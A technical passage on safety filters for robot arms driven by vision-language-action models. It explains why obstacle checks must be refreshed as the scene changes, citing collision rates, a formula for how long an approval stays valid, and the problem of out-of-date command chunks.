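An approval applies only to the scene in which the checker tested the path. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured what happens when a safety filter keeps using an old scene. They added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move for 1.5 seconds during an episode, then compared a filter that located the obstacles only at the start with one that updated their positions at every step. The first filter even had the obstacles' correct outlines from the simulator.

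| Filter | Episodes with a collision, moving obstacles |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 71% |
| Obstacles updated at every step | 27% |

These are averages over four groups of tasks. The fixed filter was barely better than no filter, and a path approved once at the start would have the same weakness. The updating filter needed 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available. When it finds no safe command, it stops the arm. It uses the VLA's attention to identify the target and treats the other objects as obstacles. This is risky because π<sub>0.5</sub>'s attention can shift to one place while its arm goes to another.

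The simplest way to keep a checked path safe is to repeat the obstacle test whenever new depth data arrives. The path stays the same, so the program only has to measure its distance from the updated obstacles. If something has moved too close to the rest of the path, the robot stops and requests a new plan.

Between updates, an approval can stay valid for at most

*T* = (planned clearance − required clearance) / *v*

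where *v* is the highest speed at which the obstacle could move towards the path, and the required clearance includes the error margins. If a path has 20 cm to spare and a hand can move at 1 m/s, the approval lasts 0.2 seconds. An unattended laptop stays where it is, so the same path can remain approved with respect to the laptop for much longer, as long as the camera can still see it.

The commands can also go out of date. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that a model computes a whole chunk from one observation, and the robot may have moved by the time the chunk is ready. If the gripper has moved 4 cm forward since the observation, displacements computed from its old position will take it 4 cm past the intended position. A monitor that adds the displacements to the gripper's latest measured position can catch this before the first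 command runs.
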